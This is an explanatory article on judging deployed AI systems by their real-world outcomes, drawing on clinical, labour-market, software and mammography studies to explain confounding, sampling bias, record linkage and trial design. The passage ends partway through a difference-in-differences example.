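# Judging AI systems by their real-world outcomes after deployment, and the sampling bias in the evidence

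## What does it mean to judge an AI system by its outcomes?

Outcome-based evaluation judges an AI system by what happens once people use it, such as whether patients recover, cars crash or borrowers repay their loans. It can supplement benchmarks and other pre-deployment tests, which mostly examine the system's own answers. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls the quality of those answers a first-order effect and the consequences of people using them second-order effects, and argues that benchmarks can address only the first-order kind. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), a paper in favour of independent certification, similarly complains that almost all AI assurance examines what models produce. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes 28 deployments in education, healthcare, software engineering and law where systems were less useful than their good benchmark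 results suggested, though these cases cannot show how common the gap is.

### An AI adviser in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. Its electronic record system includes AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check the officer's work. As the officer enters the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment, the tool analyses the notes and returns a colour with an explanation. Green means no concern, yellow means a minor concern, and red means a possible danger to the patient. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before going on, and can then change the plan or leave it alone.

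The alert is the *output*, which is what the AI system produces. The *outcome* is what happens to people or things after someone uses the output; here, whether the patient gets better. In between, a person decides what to do with the output, and that decision can change the outcome. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that examined all three at 16 Penda clinics, where 52 clinical officers had the tool and 51 did not. Physicians who reviewed 1,000 red alerts rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, followed it partly in 57.3%, and disregarded it in the rest.

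The trial's outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients whose officers had the AI (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%). The difference was not significant after statistical adjustment, though anyone looking only at the alerts would have expected the AI to help more.

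Bad output can also cause no harm. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed an earlier version of the tool and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 consultations. Officers followed the advice, fully or in part, in 67 of those 115. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result.

Recoveries are slow and expensive to record, so evaluators often settle for a *proxy outcome*, which is easier to record and stands in for the outcome of interest. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared nearly 40,000 Penda visits with and without AI Consult and had physicians grade the notes from a random sample. The physicians, who did not know which officers had the AI, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.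 Penda also phoned patients about a week after the visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

The graders saw only the notes, not the patients, so a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes can improve the grade without improving the care. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the graders and employed several of the authors. The later trial, which had no OpenAI authors, found the same pattern. Officers with the AI recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, with no detectable change in treatment failures. Good notes may be only loosely related to patients' health. Or the benefit may have been real but too small to detect, since Agweyu and colleagues had planned their trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The data don't show which explanation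 is right. The researchers say that detecting modest differences in hospitalisations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Why a raw outcome rate can mislead

A count of 102 failures means little without the number of patients. The *exposure* is the amount of use in which an outcome could have occurred, such as the number of patients, miles driven or conversations held. It is the denominator of any rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of exposure as part of the question, because a system with more users will accumulate more failures even if it is no less reliable.

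Having a denominator is not enough, though. Take two imaginary clinics with 1,000 patients each. The clinic with an AI adviser has complications in 6% of its patients and the clinic without one has them in 4%. On those figures the AI looks dangerous. Now split the patients by how ill they were on arrival:

| Patients | Complications, clinic with the AI | Complications, clinic without the AI |
|---|---|---|
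| Severely ill | 56 of 800 (7%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| Mildly ill | 4 of 200 (2%) | 24 of 800 (3%) |
| All | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |

The AI clinic gets better results than the other clinic with both severely and mildly ill patients. Its overall results are worse only because four in five of its patients are severely ill, compared with one in five at the other clinic. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

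We want to know the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened to the same patients without the AI or with a different model. Nobody can observe it, but we can estimate it from the table. If the AI clinic's patients had suffered complications at the other clinic's rates, there would have been 64 among the severely ill and 6 among the mildly ill, or 70 in all. There were actually 60, so the AI clinic had ten fewer complications than expected, although the raw rates suggested twenty too many.

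The raw rates misled because of *confounding*, a difference in outcomes between users and non-users that comes from how they differed already. Splitting by severity removes only the confounding that comes from severity. If the AI clinic also has more experienced staff, the ten avoided complications may be their doing. The split must also use severity as it stood before the AI had any say. An AI that prompts clinicians to classify more people as severely ill will move some mild cases into the severe group and improve that group's average without helping anyone. (How researchers deal with confounding, by randomising and by other means, is a subject of its own.)

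Something close to the imaginary reversal happened in the Nairobi trial. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI (2.2%) than without it (2.0%), but after Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI. The trial randomised officers rather than patients, and officers see different numbers of patients, so the split between the groups varied by clinic. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If failure is more common at some clinics than at others, pooling all the patients mixes the effect of the clinic with that of the AI, so the raw rates are not good evidence of harm. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI. The trial still doesn't establish that the tool reduces failures, because the plausible range for its effect ran from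 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

Errors can come from which cases get into the data, as well as from the comparison. *Selection bias* is error that arises when a case's chance of entering the data is related to its outcome or to the AI's effect on it. The trial lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. Together they were about 1% of everyone enrolled, but only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure. If the lost patients were disproportionately the ones who got worse, the result could shift noticeably. Korom and colleagues were missing far more data, with follow-up answers for only 38.5% of visits in the AI group. The response rate was almost identical in the other group, which is reassuring, although equal rates do not prove that the same sorts of patients answered.

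*Sampling bias* is the form of selection bias in which the recorded cases do not represent the population that the claim is about. The 2024 version of AI Consult gave advice only when an officer pressed a button, which officers did in 47% of consultations. Agweyu and colleagues reviewed 1,469 records for safety, all from consultations in which the officer had asked for help. They warn that officers may have asked more often about complex cases. Their 7.8% rate of harmful advice therefore describes only the cases that officers chose to bring to the AI. The rate could be higher or lower for a tool that reads every patient's notes.

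### What a claim about outcomes has to name

A claim about an AI system's outcomes can be checked only if it names the system and its version, the population, the outcome and its time window, and the comparison. "AI Consult reduces errors" leaves out the version, population, time window and comparison. A checkable claim from the Nairobi trial would be roughly that AI Consult 2.0, using the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, did not measurably change treatment failure within 14 days among consenting patients with acute complaints at 16 private urban clinics, compared with the same record system with the AI switched off.

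Each part of that sentence limits what one can conclude. The version includes more than the model. The 2024 and 2025 tools both used GPT-4o, but the first ran only when a user clicked and the second ran automatically. How a clinic introduces the tool also matters. In the first month of the study by Korom and colleagues, officers who could see the alerts left red ones unresolved almost as often as officers whose alerts were hidden. The rate fell substantially among officers with the tool only after Penda introduced coaching and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The trial by Agweyu and colleagues added no such incentives, so the two studies tested somewhat different things even though the product had the same name. Agweyu and colleagues regard their result as a benchmark for its time, since newer models may do better.

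The trial left out emergencies, routine check-ups and anyone unwilling or unable to take follow-up calls. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, which probably left the AI less to correct than there would be in a weaker clinic. The 14-day window would miss a benefit that takes months to appear, such as better control of blood pressure. The trial compared using GPT-4o with ordinary care at Penda, so the result doesn't show whether another model would have done better.

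The UK government similarly asks its departments to describe the comparison group clearly and, where that group is "business as usual", to document what that involved before the AI arrived (*Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated July 2025). Scores for outputs are also hard to interpret without context. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, give the example of an "11% hallucination rate", which doesn't specify 11% of what, for whom or under which conditions.

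### Monitoring and evaluation

Organisations that run AI systems already collect a great deal of data on them, usually under the heading of monitoring. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, set out what the term covers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. "Post-deployment", in their definition, is the period after a system goes into at least partial working operation. "Monitoring" is any type of measurement in that period, continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and the gathering of information. They confine the report to the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and leave out societal indicators, broad economic trends and the spread of AI models. Within that scope they distinguish six categories:

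| Category | Question |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and is its quality high? |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to the relevant regulations and directives? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

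Soon after launch, for example, Penda's staff noticed through operational monitoring that AI Consult was responding slowly because so many requests were arriving at once. They reworked the code until answers came back in under three seconds on average. Penda also tracked a human-factors measure, the share of visits in which the last alert was still red, to see whether officers were acting on the advice.

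Both figures helped Penda run the tool, but neither was enough to establish that patients were better off. In practice, monitoring mostly checks whether a system still works as intended, while outcome-based evaluation measures what difference it made. The UK guidance defines impact evaluation as the systematic assessment of whether, how far, how and why an intervention produced its intended effects, and treats technical benchmarking as a separate activity. Judging by the trial, AI Consult worked largely as its designers intended but made no measurable difference to treatment failure. Conversely, a system whose accuracy has slipped since launch may still serve people better than whatever they would otherwise use.

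NIST's definition covers both questions, and its sixth category comes close to covering outcomes. The same log can be used for monitoring and evaluation, but evaluation also needs a defined exposure and a fair comparison. Penda prepared for this by running AI Consult silently for the officers without access, so it knew which alerts they would have received. Lin and colleagues warn that without such preparation, data collected for monitoring or to satisfy a regulator can be accurate and still not support a comparison between systems. Penda also created an incentive problem when it ranked its officers by how many visits they left in red, which gave them a reason to clear the alert whether or not the patient benefited. Participants in NIST's workshops raised this problem as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its meaning once people are under pressure to improve it.

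The report draws on those workshops and a literature review. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal agencies, one for invited outside experts and a larger one with 157 attendees. The literature review began with 23 papers and grew to 87, with a cut-off of June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team classified excerpts from the papers in the same way. The main finding is that practitioners agree on the need for monitoring but that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology are still "nascent". This is evidence about what practitioners think and what authors have written; Rao and colleagues did not test how well any monitoring method works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes research into metrics for real-world impacts as "immature and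 fragmented".

The weakness is greatest in the kinds of monitoring closest to outcomes. Workshop participants were still asking how to define "impact" when monitoring large-scale impacts. For functionality, one barrier Rao and colleagues list is that the record of what turned out to be correct often arrives late, is expensive to obtain or does not exist.

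## How can an outcome be traced to the model that contributed to it?

The researchers in Nairobi could follow an alert to a patient's recovery because Penda Health ran the clinics, the record system and the AI tool inside it. Most evaluators need records from two organisations, one that knows a person used an AI system and another that knows what happened to that person later. *Linkage* means joining a record of AI use to a record of what happened afterwards to the same person, case or place. It can show that a model was involved in an outcome, but not that the model caused it.

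### Who holds the records

Suppose a bank's loan officer consults an AI system and approves a loan, and the borrower defaults two years later. To connect the default to the model, an investigator needs a record at every step:

| Step | What the record should contain | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version that produced the output | Developer or host |
| Host | When each request arrived, and from which customer | Cloud company, or the developer |
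| Application | The information sent to the model and the answer shown | Company that built the lending software |
| User | Who asked, and about which case | The same company, or the bank |
| Decision | Whether the officer followed the advice | The bank, if anyone |
| Outcome | Whether the borrower repaid | The bank or a credit agency |

Sometimes one company has several of these records. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, give the example of OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT's models, hosts them and runs the application. By contrast, the developer Mistral built the model Mistral Large, Microsoft hosts it, and other companies build applications on it. Microsoft's servers process what those companies send, but customers expect their host to keep it private. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts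 of Foundation Models*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describe the result. Developers may never see how people use their models, and application companies have the data but may be unable to share it because of privacy rules and competition. (Owners can also simply refuse.)

Even inside one company, it is easy to lose track of which model was used, because an application can keep its name while the developer replaces the model underneath. Unless the log includes the model version, a bank might learn that AI-assisted loans have started to default more often but not whether a new release is responsible. Some applications also send simple requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to a stronger model, so the log has to show which model answered each request. Even with a perfect log, differences in difficulty confound any comparison of the models' outcomes, since the stronger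 model gets the harder cases.

A model can contribute to a bad outcome without being the part that failed. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that a deployed system often contains several models, along with software that collects data and passes it between them, and that any of these can go wrong. If the lending software drops a borrower's existing debts before the model receives the application, the default is correctly linked to the model even though the software is at fault.

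### What Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop propose to connect

Stein and colleagues sort the information that exists after deployment into three kinds and argue that governments should see to it that someone connects them. Their paper lists data points that a government could start by requesting, including these:

| Kind of information | Examples | Usual supplier | A drawback they mention |
|---|---|---|---|
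| Model integration and usage | Volume of use by industry or region; minutes of downtime | Hosts | Competitors could learn where the gaps in the market are |
| Application usage | Purpose of a request, such as screening CVs; access to tools such as a web browser; anonymised chat logs | Application developers | People who know that their chats will be shared may not be typical users |
| Incidents and impacts | Refused requests and closed accounts; reports of harm | Often outside observers | A company that must report misuse has a reason to detect less of it |

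Connecting the sources is supposed to reveal things that no single source would. For example, usage data might show that many employers screen applicants with the same few AI systems. If incident reports then showed one of those systems discriminating against some applicants, a regulator would know that the problem probably extended well beyond the employer in the report.

Stein and colleagues propose this but don't test it. Most of their data points are totals. A government that knows how heavily each region uses AI can compare regions, but it can't tell whether a particular person lost their job because a particular company used a model. Of the items above, only chat logs and incident reports describe single cases, and a chat log without a name or case number can't be linked to anything that happened later.

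### Joining records of the same case or person

Hospitals are well placed to link records because each record can carry a patient or visit number. *Evaluating AI-Enabled Clinical Decision and Diagnostic Support Tools Using Real-World Data* (Zusterzeel, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) recommends monitoring a tool's inputs and outputs, how clinicians use it and what happens to patients. It also calls for recording what the clinician did, because some tools display a risk without recommending a response.

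A shared case number can connect one alert to one decision and one recovery if the patient comes back. If the patient goes to another hospital with a separate record system, the first hospital's records won't show the outcome. Penda had to phone people to find out how they were. Zusterzeel and colleagues describe another problem inside the hospital, where suppliers regularly restructure their record systems. These "refreshes" can cut a tool off from data it relies on, and an evaluator who doesn't know the date of the refresh could mistake the effect for a decline in the model.

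Outcomes that take a long time to appear are difficult for any method. In the loan example, the bank will probably have replaced the model before it knows who defaulted, so its finding will be accurate for a system that is no longer in use.

Official registers help researchers track people they have lost contact with, since a tax or death register covers nearly everyone. But registers don't usually record AI use, so researchers have to get that information from another source, such as a survey.

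*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked Danish workers' answers about AI chatbots to their earnings records. A Danish register has recorded the earnings, hours and occupation for every job each month since 2008. With Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, the researchers invited 115,000 workers to take a survey about AI chatbots in late 2023, and the same number in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including software developers, teachers, journalists and office clerks. About 25,000 people completed the survey in each round. Statistics Denmark had selected the workers from the register by personal number, so the researchers could match every respondent to an earnings record.

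At first sight, chatbot users were doing well. Compared with people who neither used chatbots nor worked for an employer that encouraged them, users earned about 9% more if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4% more if it didn't, after adjustment for occupation, age, gender and experience. The monthly records showed that these gaps were already there before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how the earnings of users and non-users changed after that date, a method called difference-in-differences. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years on, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. (The paper's earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, put that limit at 1%.)

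The finding was the same for people who used a chatbot daily and for those who said it saved them more than an hour a day, which suggests that the result wasn't due to "users" who had barely tried one. The method could also detect differences, since it showed that users had changed occupation more often than non-users. By December 2024, users' hours in their most recent occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to those of non-users. Chatbots may have helped them switch, or people new to an occupation may find chatbots especially useful.

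This study matches people to their earnings almost perfectly, but it doesn't identify which model each person used. The 2024 survey covered any AI chatbot and didn't record when each person started using one. The earnings data stop in December 2024, just before coding agents became common. So the study is good evidence about chatbots in general during their first two years, but it provides no evidence on whether one model was better for workers than another.

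### Matching by occupation or region

Researchers who don't know which individuals use AI often compare groups instead. They estimate how much of each occupation's work a language model could assist with, and check whether the most exposed occupations have fared differently. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) used this method and found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after the release of ChatGPT.

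That doesn't necessarily contradict the Danish result. Chen and colleagues compared whole occupations, including people who never used a chatbot, while Humlum and Vestergaard compared users with non-users in the same occupation. If AI raised everyone's pay in an occupation equally, only the comparison between occupations would detect it. Humlum and Vestergaard think such an effect is unlikely in Denmark, partly because the 11 occupations they studied kept a steady share of about 20% of the country's total hours and earnings.

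Group matching can mislead because exposure measures what AI could do, and an exposed occupation can change for other reasons. Employment of early-career workers in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark, as it has in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard could check whether chatbots were responsible in Denmark because they knew which employers had encouraged staff to use them. Those workplaces showed no greater decline than the others. This counts against the simplest explanation, that employers bring in chatbots and then need fewer juniors. But employers of all kinds may still have been hiring less because they expected AI to improve.

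Stein and colleagues suggest comparing regions' economic outcomes with their AI use, but this has the same problem. A city full of software companies would probably have heavy AI use and rising wages whether or not one caused the other.

### Tools that leave a signature

AI systems can also label their own work. Stein and colleagues want governments to support *agent identifiers* and *watermarks*. An agent identifier shows that an AI agent acted and which developer is accountable for it. A watermark is a pattern in AI output that software can detect. Either could preserve the connection to a model after the output leaves the application.

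*Agentic Much?* (2026), a paper on coding agents, observes that these agents leave abundant traces in software projects, such as configuration files and co-author credits, whereas tools that only complete a programmer's code leave no explicit ones. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used traces like these to identify which tools developers had adopted on GitHub, the dominant site for hosting software projects. GitHub's own agent submits its work from a named bot account, and OpenAI's Codex puts its name at the start of the label on its proposed changes. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the researchers searched for an instruction file that the tool reads when a session begins, and counted developers as adopters from the first time they edited one. For code completion, they needed confidential subscription data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

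These signatures identify a product and often a date, but not the model's version. Demirer and colleagues could compare the release dates of new models with adoption figures for Claude Code and Codex, but not for GitHub's agent, because the model behind it had no public version history in that period. Developers also combine tools. Those who adopted an autonomous agent increased their use of interactive agents roughly fivefold, so Demirer and colleagues treat adopting an autonomous agent as adopting both.

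Missing signatures also affect the comparison group, because a developer with no visible traces of AI may still be using it privately. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, when fewer people had the tools. Other changes on GitHub during that year could distort the result, so they ran the same analysis on two coding tools that don't use AI and found very small effects.

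When an output has no signature, a classifier can estimate whether AI produced it. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained one to recognise AI-generated Python functions and ran it on more than 30 million code changes by 160,097 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. The estimate is for AI as a whole, so it cannot be used to compare models.

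Openly released models are the hardest to trace. Anyone can download one and run it on a private computer, where no host logs its use. They may also be able to turn off any feature that labels its output. Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence of anyone tracking the use of open models. Surveys can still detect this use, because people can report it wherever the model runs, though they may not know which model it was.

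### What wrong links do to a comparison

Suppose two models are each used in 10,000 cases. The first leads to harm in 2% of its cases and the second in 4%, but 20% of each model's cases are mistakenly recorded as the other's.

The first model's file contains 8,000 of its own cases, with 160 harms, and 2,000 of the second model's, with 80 harms. That is 240 harms in 10,000 cases, or 2.4%. The second model's file contains 320 harms from its own cases and 40 from the first model's, which is 360 in 10,000, or 3.6%. The files therefore show a gap of 1.2 percentage points, when the true gap is 2.

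If two models are used equally and the error rate is *e* in both directions, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, which here is 0.6. At an error rate of 50%, the measured gap is zero. An evaluator who knows the error rate can divide 1.2 by 0.6 to recover the true gap of 2 points. To find the error rate, someone has to check a sample of links against a reliable source.

Misattribution distorts the harm rate of a newly released model more, because the model has fewer cases of its own. Suppose the safer, older model has 90,000 cases, the riskier new one has 10,000, and 20% of each model's cases are attributed to the other. The new model's record then contains 18,000 cases that belong to the older model and only 8,000 of its own, and its apparent harm rate falls from 4% to 2.6%.

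These errors make models look more alike, so a finding of "no difference" is weak evidence when outcomes are poorly linked to models. Errors that depend on the outcome can even reverse the ranking. In the example of the two equally used models, suppose the cases are counted correctly, but investigators looking into harms blame the better-known first model for 30% of the harms involving the second. The first model then appears to have 320 harms and the second 280, so the safer model looks more dangerous.

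### How the choice of outcome changes the verdict

Even when outcomes can be linked perfectly to models, the evaluator has to choose which outcome to use. Demirer and colleagues measured several outcomes for AI coding tools. Their data cover more than 100,000 developers and three generations of tools: code completion, interactive agents that work while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that work on a task independently and return finished changes. The table shows average activity after adopting all three, as a multiple of activity before adoption.

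| What the researchers counted | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Someone who counted only lines of code would report a much larger effect than someone who counted only releases.

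Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in some stores and hardly at all in one. But total use of new apps in their first three months, which they inferred from ratings and downloads, hasn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and there isn't enough data to tell which.

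They say the gains shrink because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25. A value below 1 means that a surplus of one is a poor replacement for a shortage of the other. Suppose that a 1% increase in code would by itself raise the next stage's output by 0.5%. If the amount of code grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays fixed, the next stage's output in their model grows by a factor of (0.5 × *A*⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3). Doubling the code would therefore raise that output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

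The figures are averages of each developer's percentage change, so occasional programmers can affect them a lot. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, though together they produce only 11% more. The result for releases also comes from a much smaller group, because the researchers had to leave out anyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption. Some of the drop from 180% to 30% could therefore be due to the difference in who was counted. This probably doesn't explain most of the drop, since the gains are already much smaller at the level of projects.

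The outcomes that matter most are often the hardest to trace to an AI tool. Commits are only a proxy outcome, but evaluators can easily connect them to a developer and a tool. Releases are closer to what people want from software, but they are rarer and come later. App use is closer still, but marketplace data record only when an app appeared and how much people used it, not whether its developer used AI to write it. Measuring several stages for the same people, as Demirer and colleagues did as far as releases, shows how much of an early gain remains at later stages.

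Measuring a final outcome for one group can also miss a benefit that went to another. The Danish study found no effect on workers' earnings, but 85% of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other tasks at work. If those tasks were worth doing, the benefit may have gone to employers or their customers. Company accounts might have shown it, but Humlum and Vestergaard had those only up to 2022.

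## How can the AI's effect be separated from everything else?

Linking an outcome to an AI system doesn't show what would have happened without it. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh while listening to an infant's chest, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She says that on any other day she would have missed the sound and sent the child home, and she credits AI Consult, the tool at Penda Health's clinics, with helping her. She may well be right, but nobody can repeat the visit without the tool to check. People also remember a rescue more easily than an alert that changed nothing.

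Comparing many users with many non-users doesn't solve the problem, because people choose whether to use AI. Suppose programmers who use an AI tool finish 12 tasks a week and those who don't finish 8. If the users would have finished 11 without the tool, it adds only 1 task, and the other 3 come from the kind of programmers they are. In general:

**Difference between users and non-users = effect of the AI on its users + difference that would exist without the AI**

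The last term is confounding, which can make an AI system look better or worse than it is. It made the chatbots look better in the Danish earnings data, and it made the AI adviser look harmful in the example of the two clinics. Researchers have several ways of removing it, and the weaker ones rely more on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who gets the AI. The groups are then alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured. Any remaining confounding is due to chance and tends to be smaller in larger trials. The researchers have to compare everyone according to the group they were assigned to, including people who were given the AI and ignored it. Comparing only the people who followed its advice would reintroduce self-selection.

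MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is a trial of this kind in Sweden's breast screening programme. Ordinarily, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers, so their rate is a good test of whether screening missed something important.

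Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,934 women who joined in 2021 and 2022:

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

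The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and they succeeded because the top of the range is 18% higher. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. That is correct for the women in the trial, but the data are also compatible with no reduction or a modest increase. The trial is better evidence that AI let radiologists do 44% less reading without a large increase in missed dangerous cancers.

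Screening with AI also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. That is 1.4 more per 1,000, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The rest of the extra cancers could be ones the next screening would have caught, in which case earlier treatment may help, or ones that would never have caused harm. The panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But finding harmless cancers would also raise the sensitivity figure, so the interval cancer rate is safer evidence.

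A trial that waits for outcomes like these will usually end up testing an old version of the product. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software, Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers screening had found, up from 87.1%. The share did not improve for interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%), so the upgrade may do little for the outcome MASAI was designed to measure.

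### Spillover in the Nairobi trial

MASAI randomised individual women. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinical officers at Penda, because an officer can't realistically alternate between using the AI and working as if they had never seen it.

Randomising by officer makes a trial less precise, since patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. Statisticians account for this similarity by dividing the number of patients by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per officer and *ρ* is the share of the variation in outcomes that is due to differences between officers. The Nairobi trial had about 91 patients per officer. If *ρ* were only 0.01, its 9,347 patients would provide about as much information as 4,900 patients randomised individually.

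Randomising officers also doesn't stop *spillover*, where the AI affects people in the group without it. Officers from both groups worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases. If those without the tool picked up 30% of its benefit from their colleagues, a true reduction of 10 treatment failures per 1,000 patients would look like a reduction of 7. A faulty setting also briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the AI, affecting 45 visits. Another 306 patients saw officers from both groups, and the researchers left them out. Agweyu and colleagues expect any spillover to have made the groups look more alike. They could have prevented most of it by randomising whole clinics, but there were only 16.

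Spillover is probably not the main reason the trial found no clear benefit for patients, because the two groups' notes still differed greatly. Officers with the AI had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Their care of patients changed less. The trial found no detectable difference in whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics or in how many people with high blood pressure started treatment. In the AI group, 14 patients died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the other group, but these numbers are far too small to show whether the AI affected those outcomes.

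The AI may have saved money. Patients in the AI group spent about $0.15 less on antibiotics after adjustment, while the model cost about $0.04 per patient. But the researchers decided on this analysis after the trial, and the $0.04 doesn't include the cost of building and running the rest of the tool.

Trials can also randomise what people do with an AI's output. In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, an AI tool scored mammograms that had been read as normal. Researchers invited the women with the top 6.9% of scores to take part and randomly chose which of them would have an MRI scan. The first results cover the cancers that MRI found. They can't show whether the women were better off, because only one group had the scan. The main outcome, advanced cancer within 27 months, can show this, but only for women with high scores,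 since nobody else could join.

### A/B tests

An A/B test is a randomised trial inside a live product. The company's software randomly gives some users version A and others version B, and logs what they do. These tests cost little, can involve millions of people, and can keep up with new releases better than a trial like MASAI can.

Company tests are often weak in what they compare and measure. A test of two models can show which is better, but not whether users would do better without either. Logs contain clicks, ratings and subscriptions, which are only proxies for whether the answer helped. A company could record who had which version and link this to later outcomes, but it would have to plan this before the test.

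The test also requires that one user's access to the AI doesn't affect another user's outcome. Suppose a job site has 1,000 applicants for 100 interviews, and gives a randomly chosen half of them an AI tool that improves their applications. The applicants with the tool get 60 interviews and the rest get 40, so the AI appears to raise the chance of an interview from 8% to 12%. But if every applicant had the tool, there would still be only 100 interviews, so the average chance would be 10%, the same as before the tool existed. Spillover between users, which could hide a benefit in Nairobi, here creates one that disappears when everyone has the tool.

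The site could instead give the AI to every applicant in some cities and to none in others. That would keep the groups apart if people mostly apply for jobs where they live. But the result would be less precise, because there are far fewer cities than applicants. Spillover can also occur between one user's messages. If the software picks a model separately for each message, a good answer from one model can improve the user's next question to the other. Assigning each user to one model for the whole test is safer.

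### Staggered roll-outs

Organisations often introduce AI without randomising anything. Comparing outcomes before and after is then unreliable because other things change too. Korom and colleagues report that Penda had spent years on quality programmes and had already tried a rule-based advice system and an earlier AI assistant. Someone comparing outcomes before and after AI Consult was introduced could credit it with improvements from any of these.

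If some sites get the AI before others, researchers can use difference-in-differences, as Humlum and Vestergaard did for Danish workers. The calculation is:

**Effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)**

Suppose some clinics introduce an AI adviser in March, and reviewers record the share of visits with a treatment error:

| Clinics | Before March | After March | Change |
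|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI | 10% | 7% | −3 points |
| Did not adopt it | 9% | 8% | −1 point |

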